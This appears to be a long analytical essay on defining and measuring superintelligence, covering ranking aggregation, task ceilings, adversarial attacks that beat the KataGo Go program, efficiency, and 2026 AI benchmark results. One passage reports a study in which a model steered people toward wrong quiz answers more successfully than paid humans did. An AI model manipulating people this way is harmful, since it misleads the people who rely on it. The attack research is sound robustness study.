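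The theorem doesn't apply to weighted averages because they use the sizes of scores as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the economist Amartya Sen's argument that judging what is best for a society may require information beyond people's rankings, such as comparable measurements of their welfare. For intelligence, the equivalent would be a way to establish that ten points in diagnosis are worth as much as ten points in negotiation. Without that, harsher marking can reverse the result, as it did for the uneven AI.

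Arrow's theorem is not much of a problem for the idea of superintelligence. A comparison between people and one machine has only two candidates, so no cycle can occur. And if a machine ranks first in every domain, any reasonable method of combining the rankings will also put it first. The theorem is more of a problem for ranking several machines. Three AI systems could each outperform people in every domain and still beat one another in a cycle, leaving none as the most intelligent.

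### When the cycles disappear

Arrow's theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, but real rankings usually have some pattern. Gordienko and colleagues study three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority result, the first two when the number of voters is odd:

- **Single-peaked rankings:** the models can stand in a line so that each measure has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
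- **Group-separable rankings:** within any selection of three or more models, all the measures agree that some group belongs entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Nearly identical rankings:** any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

Rankings can be single-peaked even when different models come first on different measures. In a subject on human ageing, an early version of GPT-4 came first on length and second on both accuracy and time, while a later version came first on accuracy and GPT-3.5 came first on time. The rankings are single-peaked with the early version in the middle of the line, and it beats each of the others by two measures to one. When rankings of three models are single-peaked, the middle model never comes last. In the formal-logic example, each model comes last once, so no ordering of the models makes the rankings single-peaked. *Notes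 to Arrow’s Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) makes the same point about the voting cycle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century.

Cycles are fairly uncommon in any one comparison, although a search can find one in most subjects. Gordienko and colleagues tried many combinations of models and measures, and the majority ranking was consistent in 93.65 per cent of nearly 200,000 cases. Random rankings would have given 66.64 per cent. With three measures, the ranking was always consistent when all three measured accuracy, but only 80.84 per cent of the time when they measured accuracy, time and length.

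The voters in this study are different measurements of the same test, so it doesn't show how often cycles would occur among domains such as diagnosis and negotiation. It does suggest that the frequency of cycles depends on how much the voters disagree. If the general factor in AI benchmark scores extends to most abilities, AI systems will rank in a similar order in most domains, and cycles should be rare.

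### What changes with infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem does not apply when there are infinitely many voters, and there are infinitely many possible environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) uses this to compare agents without making any single environment a dictator. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. An ultrafilter specifies which groups of environments are large enough to decide the election.

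Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the rule by treating environments as voters and calling these groups "majorities". An empty group is never a majority, and adding voters to a majority leaves it a majority. If a group is not a majority, the voters outside it form one. Less intuitively, the voters that two majorities have in common must also form a majority, which keeps the ranking consistent. If one majority puts A above B and another puts B above C, the voters in both put A above C, so A ranks above C.

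With finitely many environments, these requirements always produce a dictator, a single environment whose vote decides every comparison. The voters common to all the majorities would themselves be a majority. If there were two or more of them, splitting them would give a smaller majority that left some of them out, which is impossible because they belong to every majority. So there can be only one. Relying on one environment would be a poor way to measure intelligence, because Alexander shows that in any single environment without randomness, an agent that ignores everything around it can match the best performance by repeating the right list of actions.

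With infinitely many environments, the majorities can keep getting smaller without shrinking to one voter. Mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist, and that nobody can give a concrete example of one.

Under these ultrafilters, no finite group of environments is a majority, so an agent could lose every test that anyone will ever run and still count as the more intelligent one. The Legg-Hutter score has almost the opposite bias. Alexander points out that it depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex.

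Under an ultrafilter, if all environments are divided in two, one half must also be a majority, and the other then counts for nothing. This holds even if they are divided by whether the agent's first observation is an even or an odd number. Different halves can be the majority under different ultrafilters, and the same two agents can then be ranked in opposite orders. Alexander sees this as an advantage, because different ultrafilters might capture different types of intelligence. But it means that the choice of ultrafilter affects the ranking, as the choice of weights does, and is even harder to justify in practice.

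### How much "virtually all" gives up

A system that is superior in only virtually all domains doesn't dominate people, so the weights matter again, but usually much less than they do for the uneven AI. If an AI leads by an average of *L* points across most domains and trails by *D* points in one, it has the higher overall score as long as that one domain's share of the total weight is less than

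*L* / (*L* + *D*).

The uneven AI leads by an average of 27.5 points in diagnosis and drafting and trails by 60 in negotiation, so the person comes out ahead overall only if negotiation counts for more than the 31.4 per cent found earlier. If an AI leads by 30 points in each of 99 domains and trails by 60 in one, the person comes out ahead only if that one domain counts for more than a third of the total. With equal weights, it counts for 1 per cent and the AI leads by an average of 29.1 points.

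Judging a system by its average, however, assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. That is reasonable when the system does many separate jobs, since people can do the ones it is bad at, but not when a single job needs several abilities at once. For example, a pilot who is superb at everything except landing has an excellent average but can't fly passengers safely.

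## Hard cases for the claim of superiority in every domain

Agreeing on a list of domains doesn't settle whether a machine could lead in all of them. A superintelligence could not beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe, vote in an election or know what a stranger dreamt last night. Most such examples can be handled by wording the claim more carefully. A harder problem comes from research on Go, which shows that a program can outplay every human champion and still make mistakes an amateur would avoid.

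### Tasks with a ceiling

Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, and a player who knows the right reply to each never loses. No machine, however intelligent, can do better than draw against such a player. Good's definition requires a machine to "far surpass" people at every intellectual activity, so no machine can meet it if we take it literally.

Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an online encyclopedia entry, deals with hard cases by grading performance in each domain separately.

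| Level | Performance in one domain |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Nobody could possibly do better |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than every human by a significant margin |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than every human most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, with some strengths and weaknesses |
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans |

On this scale, a superintelligence is either strongly superhuman or optimal in each cognitive domain. Perfect tic-tac-toe qualifies, even though a careful child can play equally well. Dominance also allows ties, so definitions of superintelligence need only a small qualifier, that the machine must do better than humans wherever that is possible.

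The limit on how well anyone can play tic-tac-toe comes from the rules, and it disappears if the players can act outside them. Arbital points out that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage its opponent. That would be a different task, with far more room for better strategy.

When people already get close to the maximum score on a test, error rates show the size of a machine's lead better than scores do. If a person reads 98 out of 100 road signs correctly, a machine can lead by at most two points. But a machine that misread only two signs in a million would make mistakes 10,000 times less often, which matters a great deal to anyone in a self-driving car.

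In games of hidden information, even the best player loses sometimes. In Fog of War chess, players can't see the whole board, so a sound move may run into a piece the player couldn't have known about. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a program called Obscuro that won 834 games out of 1,000 against the previous best program, drew 33 and lost 133. Its developers judged it superhuman after testing it against people, including the top-ranked player. Some of its losses may have been due to mistakes, but a perfect player would lose some games too, so a definition that required a superintelligence to win every time would be wrong for such games.

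### What physics, computation and missing information rule out

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence.

| Limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Sending signals faster than light, or computing without using energy |
| Real time | Getting the results of an experiment early, unless an accurate simulation can replace it |
| Physical manipulation | Building things instantly or for free, or arranging matter in every way that logic allows |
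| Missing information | Predicting or controlling the world perfectly from imprecise and incomplete measurements |
| Computational complexity | Solving every large problem exactly in a reasonable time |
| Logic | Proving every mathematical truth, or working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop |

These limits mean that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They don't undermine its superiority over people, because people face the same limits, usually with slower brains and worse instruments. Nobody can predict fair coin tosses better than chance, so a machine that gets half of them right is doing as well as possible.

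They also don't show that a superintelligence would be weak. Arbital compares it to a supernova, whose heat is finite but would still kill someone in a flame-retardant suit. For example, the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature, so a one-watt device working at that minimum could erase more than 300 billion billion bits a second. The speed of light is sometimes a tighter constraint. A signal needs about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, enough time for a processor running at two billion cycles a second to complete about 130 million cycles, so a mind spread across the planet would have to do much of its thinking locally.

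Limits from complexity theory often concern the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions frequently work well with far less computing. A delivery company doesn't need the shortest possible route through a thousand towns if it can find one nearly as short. Genewein and colleagues conclude that none of the six limits makes it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate. It is overconfident to say that a superintelligence could certainly do these things, or to cite the limits as proof that it couldn't.

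The claim that a superintelligence exceeds humans in every domain needs a qualifier when one side has information the other lacks. Anyone who has told nobody what they dreamt last night can beat a superintelligence at describing the dream. That advantage comes from private evidence and doesn't show that the person reasons better. A fair comparison gives both sides the same information, or at least the same opportunity to gather it.

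Go illustrates how limits on computation can make perfect performance unattainable. Perfect play must exist, as it does in tic-tac-toe, but the game has about 10^172 possible positions. A computer that checked 10^30 of them every second would need about 10^142 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Unless someone finds an enormous shortcut, every Go program will have weaknesses.

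### Superhuman on average, beatable in the worst case

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. It examines possible continuations before each move, and plays better the more positions it examines. To find its weaknesses, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). That program played a great many games against frozen copies of KataGo. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

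The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at this setting. The attacker plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, but it defeats KataGo by leading it into serious blunders. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the decisive loss.

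So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. This cycle occurs within one domain and on one measure, winning, unlike the cycles among language models described earlier, which arose because several measures gave different rankings.

Searching more positions helped KataGo, but it still lost 36 games out of 50 when it searched 10 million positions a move, which would take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues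 knew, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the losing positions to its training. This stopped the original attacker from winning, but new attackers succeeded. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training a new attacker. The other used a Go program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network. The researchers trained a new attacker against each of the three defences.

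| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on examples of the attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder, as *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research, also reports. After the nine rounds, a separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 positions a move but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Learning to resist known attacks was also easier than finding them, which took 18 times as much computing power during the nine rounds. But the defended program did not learn to resist this type of attack in general. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one,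 and a person who had learned to avoid one could avoid the others about as easily. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust but still vulnerable.

The KataGo project reported in September 2026 that its new transformer networks were training well. They may play better, but the transformer tested in 2024 lost 78 per cent of its games, which is a good reason not to expect the new design alone to remove the weakness.

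In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one with a head start of two stones. Pelrine had already won many games against KataGo, so the victory was a first only for more conventional play, though PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented it simply as a first. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), valued the head start at about 17 points and reported that Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points after choosing an opening that left KataGo little room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

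Shin's victory is consistent with KataGo being superhuman and shows roughly how large its lead is under those conditions. Without a head start, Lee Sedol lost to a Go program by four games to one in 2016, and Ke Jie lost by three games to none in 2017. A handicap measures a lead in units that players understand, which most definitions of superintelligence don't provide, but it measures the lead only in ordinary play. Pelrine won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, so the same program can be about two stones ahead of the world champion and much more than nine stones behind someone who knows its weakness.

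"Superhuman" at a game therefore usually means better than people on average, against opponents who play normally. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about a program that plays an online strategy game, defines the term unusually clearly. The program came first in ten weekly standings, had the highest rating among 14,616 players and was significantly ahead of each of the two strongest humans. These results don't show how it would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

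The Go attackers had an advantage that Shin's opponents lack, because they could practise millions of times against a frozen copy of the program. A person who kept losing in the same way would also change tactics, and Tseng and colleagues suggest letting programs do this too. These differences weaken the comparison with human players, but many AI systems do stay fixed after release, so their attackers have the same advantage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues give reasons to expect the opposite: an attacker in Go can only make legal moves, the programs are far above human level, and they train by playing against an opponent who is trying to win.

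A definition of superintelligence thus needs to specify whether it concerns average or worst-case performance. Average performance may be enough for writing novels, since bad ones can be discarded, but the worst case matters more for guarding a bank or flying a plane, especially if someone is trying to cause a failure.

### Domains without an agreed standard

Unlike Go, art, ethics and wisdom have no rules that determine who did better, although Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence includes wisdom. People can still make some comparisons in these domains. Almost everyone would agree that Shakespeare wrote better plays than most schoolchildren, and that someone who gives to a stranger in need behaves better than someone who robs him.

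Each of these domains has parts that people can test. A novelist can avoid contradictions in a plot and imitate the speech of different characters. A moral adviser can predict how a policy would affect people, notice someone whose interests everyone else has forgotten, and point out when a person's principles conflict. A machine could be clearly better than people at all of this. But two careful people could agree on every fact about farming and still disagree about how much a chicken's suffering matters. That question has no agreed answer to score against, so no test could show that a machine answers it better than people do.

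A blind comparison is a reasonable way to judge art. If nearly all readers, with widely varied tastes, preferred a machine's novels to the best human ones without knowing which were which, it would be perverse to deny that the machine wrote better novels. If readers were evenly split, the result would depend on whose taste counts, much as an overall intelligence score depends on how much weight each ability gets. Researchers could test wisdom by asking people years later whether they were glad they took the machine's advice, but this is slow, and people can't know how the alternative would have turned out.

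Human judges also become less reliable as a machine becomes more persuasive, because it can win their approval without giving better advice. The definition must therefore be qualified again, to cover only the parts of these domains that have a standard independent of the machine's influence. "Superhuman at ethics" has no clear meaning until someone states the standard.

### Tasks that only people can do

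Being human is part of some tasks. An AI might understand every party's economic policy better than any citizen does, but it can't cast a better vote, because votes in a democracy count equally. A camera may record a robbery more accurately than a bystander remembers it, but a court can put the bystander under oath and punish them for lying. An AI might give better advice than a friend, but people also value friends for their shared past and for choosing to spend part of a limited life with them.

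These cases don't refute the definition, because they aren't about performance. A Nobel laureate can't cast someone else's vote better than that person can, and the most charming person in the world can't be a better version of a particular old friend. If superiority makes no sense between two people in some role, a machine's failure to achieve it isn't evidence about the machine's intelligence. Some of these barriers are also just rules, and a society that changed them to let machines vote or testify wouldn't make the machines more intelligent.

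This exception is easy to apply too broadly. Patients may want a human doctor to break bad news, but it doesn't follow that only a human can diagnose the disease. A useful test is whether the result would lose its value if people found out who had produced it. A correct diagnosis would still be useful if a machine had made it, but a letter of condolence may not console a reader who learns that the sender had a machine write it and never looked at it.

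These cases are harder to exclude from economic definitions. If customers pay for a human priest, athlete or carer partly because that person is human, a machine may never take over all valuable work, however capable it becomes. It could then be superintelligent under a definition based on cognitive ability but not under one based on the whole economy.

### Efficiency as an alternative definition

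Some writers ask whether people could ever correct a machine, instead of whether it outperforms them. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an Arbital article by Yudkowsky, defines an agent as efficient relative to someone, within a domain, if it "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance". The definition has separate parts for estimates and strategies.

An agent is epistemically efficient if people can't predict which way its estimates are wrong. For example, a superintelligence would not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun (roughly 10^57), and its estimate might be off by 10 per cent. But nobody should expect to predict that it will guess too low because it has forgotten how light hydrogen atoms are, since it could think of that too and adjust its estimate.

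Instrumental efficiency applies the same idea to choices. Let *U* measure how well an outcome serves the agent's goals, let *π*₀ be the strategy the agent chooses, and let *π*₁ be any other strategy that a human can think of. The agent is instrumentally efficient if, for every such *π*₁,

E[*U* | *π*₀] ≥ E[*U* | *π*₁],

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose somebody predicts that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips will follow a plan that yields a million of them, and a listener immediately thinks of one that would yield two million. If the AI is efficient, it won't follow the first plan, unless that plan is better than it looks or the second has a hidden flaw. The listener still can't predict that it will follow the second plan, because it may have found a third that is better than both.

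Stock prices illustrate the part about estimates. If traders could tell that a $100 share would be worth $110 next month, they would buy it now and push the price up until the predictable gain was gone. The price may still rise or fall by 10 per cent, but hardly anyone can reliably say which. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes the Super Mario games. The people selling him the shares know about the games too, so the price already reflects their popularity. Yudkowsky and Soares note that "efficient" here means only hard to exploit, not wise or fair. They add that some of their friends did beat the market when Covid lockdowns began.

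Markets set prices but don't choose plans, so chess serves as the comparison for strategies. When a strong engine makes a move that looks like a mistake, an ordinary player should assume it is good and look for the reason. Most people watching Magnus Carlsen should do the same, but Stockfish, a chess engine, can find real mistakes in his play. Efficiency is always relative to an observer, and it requires a big gap in skill. A player facing someone only moderately better usually loses but sometimes correctly spots a blunder.

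Efficiency handles several of the hard cases well. A perfect tic-tac-toe player is efficient because nobody can name a better move. Unavoidable ignorance and bad luck don't count against an agent. Nobody has to choose weights. People don't need to agree on ethics to apply the test, because an agent's strategies are judged by its own goals.

Efficiency is also a much stricter standard than being superhuman on average, as KataGo shows. Someone who has studied KataGo's weakness can predict that it will blunder in certain positions and greatly overestimate its chances there, so it is inefficient in both senses. An observer who assumed that every strange move in those games was sound would have been wrong. Yudkowsky writes in his article that even when chess engines were far above human level, their apparent mistakes could still be real ones.

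One commenter on the article argues that a superintelligence must be efficient. If it is better than people at everything, it is also better at predicting its own errors, so it would know about any bias that people could predict and would correct it. The argument is valid, but it depends on the system being better at everything. A system that was superhuman in virtually all domains might still be worse than people at noticing its own mistakes, which is roughly KataGo's problem.

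However, an agent could be efficient without surpassing the best human at anything, if it exactly matched the best estimate and the best plan that any human could produce. Efficiency is therefore a weaker standard than definitions under which a superintelligence must "far" or "greatly" exceed humans. A single predictable error is enough to disprove efficiency, but years without finding one do not prove it, because people may not have looked in the right place, as with KataGo between 2019 and 2022.

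### Whether corporations are superintelligent

People sometimes argue that large companies are already superintelligences. Yudkowsky rejects this because companies are not efficient, in the sense that outsiders can often see when one is making a mistake. A company's share price may jump, for example, when it finally dismisses a bad chief executive. The share price can be efficient even when the company is not, because investors who know that the chief executive is bad can trade on that knowledge. Their trades don't remove the chief executive, so the mistake can last for years.

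Yudkowsky adds that if companies were efficient, someone could get the best nuclear power station any human could imagine just by writing a good enough contract, but nobody expects this to work. DeepMind's threshold also excludes companies, almost by definition, because a superintelligence has to beat an organisation of that size.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, replied that this was largely a dispute about a word. He agreed that a company might not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but said he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on efficiency, which means roughly being "smarter in every way". Most arguments concern systems that are smarter in some ways. In his view, the loss of a system's last weakness doesn't change the safety problem or the system's economic value in kind. It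 only makes it harder for people to contribute anything useful.

Christiano also thought that assuming an AI is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier, and that an idealised corporation is a better starting point for thinking about AI than an idealised person. A response in the same discussion defends efficiency as a quick answer to people who expect a very capable AI to overlook something obvious, but concedes that the conclusion often doesn't require such a strong assumption.

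Yudkowsky is more convincing about companies, since their mistakes are often obvious to outsiders, but Christiano is right about what follows from this. A swindler can take someone's savings without being better than the victim at cooking, parenting or chess, and a company can ruin a town's water supply while making obvious mistakes. Whether a system could get the better of people depends on which abilities that would take and whether the system has them, and it may have them long before it is superior in every domain.

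## How the AI systems of 2026 compare with people

By the end of 2026, AI systems had outperformed trained people at several kinds of difficult intellectual work. The human comparison groups range from about three specialists per task to every mathematician who has tried to solve a particular problem since 1859. Many of the results come from Anthropic's Claude models, which include the Opus and Fable series, and OpenAI's GPT models.

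### Mathematics

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. If this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

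Volunteers spent the next day checking the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code compiles, that its final theorem is the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof, so the hypothesis is proved.

Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years, and comparing an AI with all of them is a tougher test than most definitions of superintelligence require. But the claimed proof came from a person, Alpöge, working with an AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to imitate a method that had already settled a similar question about curves over finite fields. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November. *A claimed proof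 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's contrast between this repeated, expert-guided work and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are better evidence of what a model can do with little help. Neither release shows how often the models fail, since companies choose which results to announce.

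The proof also resembles the earlier example of an argument whose steps people can check but which nobody can follow as a whole. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that it has about 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. Reading one line a minute without stopping would take about 32 years. Maier reports that Alpöge has not mastered large parts of it and that a version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler. If mathematicians come to understand it, that would give some support to Deutsch's view that people can understand anything that can be explained.

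Tests with many problems give a better idea of how consistent a model is. Tier 4, the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, consists of research-level problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of Tier 4. The best score had been about 5 per cent when the tier was launched in July 2025. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. The score is the share of problems solved, so it doesn't show how far ahead of mathematicians the model is. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions are worth asking, which the test doesn't measure.

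### Choosing research experiments

Computing time is expensive, so AI researchers have to choose which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and models do this on eight tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The person or model described each experiment, and a separate AI wrote the code and reported the results. This AI was the same for everyone. Each attempt was limited to five days and 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip.

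Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 specialists, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. The specialists had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and were paid to read up on the field first. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

The main measure compares the chip time that AI models and specialists need to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the specialists, so it could reach in about 17 hours of chip time a score that took them 40. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a specialist's. The efficiency estimate is very uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

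The best of about three specialists is also far from the best in the world, and specialists who could use AI would presumably have done better. The tasks were easier to score than most real research. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the specialists to 0.54 times. If Opus 5.5's efficiency fell as much, its lead would almost disappear. But the specialists could see their scores, and they would probably have done worse without them too.

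Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found no fundamentally new ideas, meaning none had a major component that was missing from the published literature. The specialists' submissions contained no fundamentally new ideas either. About 72 per cent combined existing methods, 20 per cent adjusted a standard recipe and 8 per cent changed the structure of a borrowed component. The result is therefore little evidence of whether people are more inventive, and 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

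People had one clear advantage. The strongest specialists first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

How fast the models are improving depends on the measure. Their efficiency relative to the specialists has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the chip time used, has doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of speeding up.

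TasteVal gives everyone a fixed problem, so it doesn't test how well they choose problems. Anthropic built a separate benchmark for this, TASTE, from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those judgements 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, at its highest effort setting, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent agreement. This suggests that the model's judgement was worse than the researchers', but the test can't prove it, because a model with better judgement than theirs would also disagree with them.

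### Diagnosis and software

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The AI and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the AI correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

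These are large leads over people with relevant training. But a generalist would normally refer the hardest cases to a specialist, so the study doesn't show that the system beats the best doctor for each disease, let alone a hospital team. Simulated patients are also easier to assess, because real patients forget things and contradict themselves, and somebody has to notice that they look unwell.

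The most demanding test in software is FrontierCode 2.0, which the company Cognition launched in October. It measures whether the person in charge of a project would accept an AI's changes to the code. This is harder than passing automated tests, since working code can still be badly organised. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 49.1 per cent for Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Maintainers reject many changes from human programmers too, so without a score for skilled programmers on the same tasks, this figure doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 is better or worse than they are.

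AI systems have also completed some very large jobs. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI translated from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found in the widely used Linux operating system. Translation suits AI particularly well because the AI can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's at every stage, while most new software has no finished version to compare with.

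### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can forecast political events, and that trained people are already close to that limit.

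Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not get meaningfully ahead of people still held for forecasting in late 2025. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a test called ForecastBench, reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were ahead of every language model. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Even if models have since drawn level, that would not contradict the prediction.

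The limit on forecasting is easier to examine in Jaffe and Sherburn's work, which tested how well models predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments rather than election results. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.608, in units of a run's typical change between scores. Because repeated experiments vary by chance, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211 in the same units. The best models had closed about half the gap between these two errors, so they could still improve a lot on this task before reaching the limit set by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't ask people to make the same predictions. For elections, the important question is how close people already are to the limit, which is very hard to measure because nobody can rerun an election.

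The evidence on persuasion fits the prediction less well. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards either right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded more often than human persuaders in both cases, even though the human persuaders earned a bonus for success.

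This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because the human persuaders were not trained and people risk far less by giving a wrong quiz answer than by handing over their savings. But the model was much weaker than those of late 2026, and it would be surprising if professional salespeople or fraudsters were enough better than ordinary persuaders to stay ahead of the newer models for long. The prediction about persuasion therefore looks likely to fail, while the one about forecasting remains open.

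### Memory, learning and long projects

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides cognition into ten domains and compares AI with a well-educated adult. Each domain counts for 10 per cent of the score, so a system that matched such an adult in all ten would score 100 per cent. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) cites totals of 27 per cent for GPT-4 (2023) and 57 per cent for GPT-5 (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues break the totals down as follows.

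| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these scores probably understate the abilities of current models. The framework also can't detect superintelligence, because the score in each domain is capped at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 had all ten points for mathematics, so a model that could prove the Riemann hypothesis unaided would score no higher in that domain.

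The score of zero for storing long-term memories is the most striking weakness. A new employee gradually learns which colleague to ask and which customer always pays late. An AI model can keep notes, but using it doesn't normally change its underlying network, so it starts the next job without much of what it worked out in the last one. Better notes could make up for some of this, but they help less with skills that are hard to put into words.

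AI systems are much better at learning within a single task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached human parity on it in September 2026. This is important because earlier models were weak at unfamiliar problems. But the games are short, so they don't test whether a system can remember what happened a month ago.

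The evidence about long projects covers only a few weeks of work. TasteVal attempts lasted at most five days. In 43 per cent of its attempts, Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 of the 40 hours of chip time, compared with 21 per cent for GPT-5, so newer models make better use of a long attempt. The software translation took under two weeks, and the work on the Riemann hypothesis took about six, with a number theorist guiding it. None of this shows that an AI could manage a project on its own for a year, as DeepMind's threshold might require.

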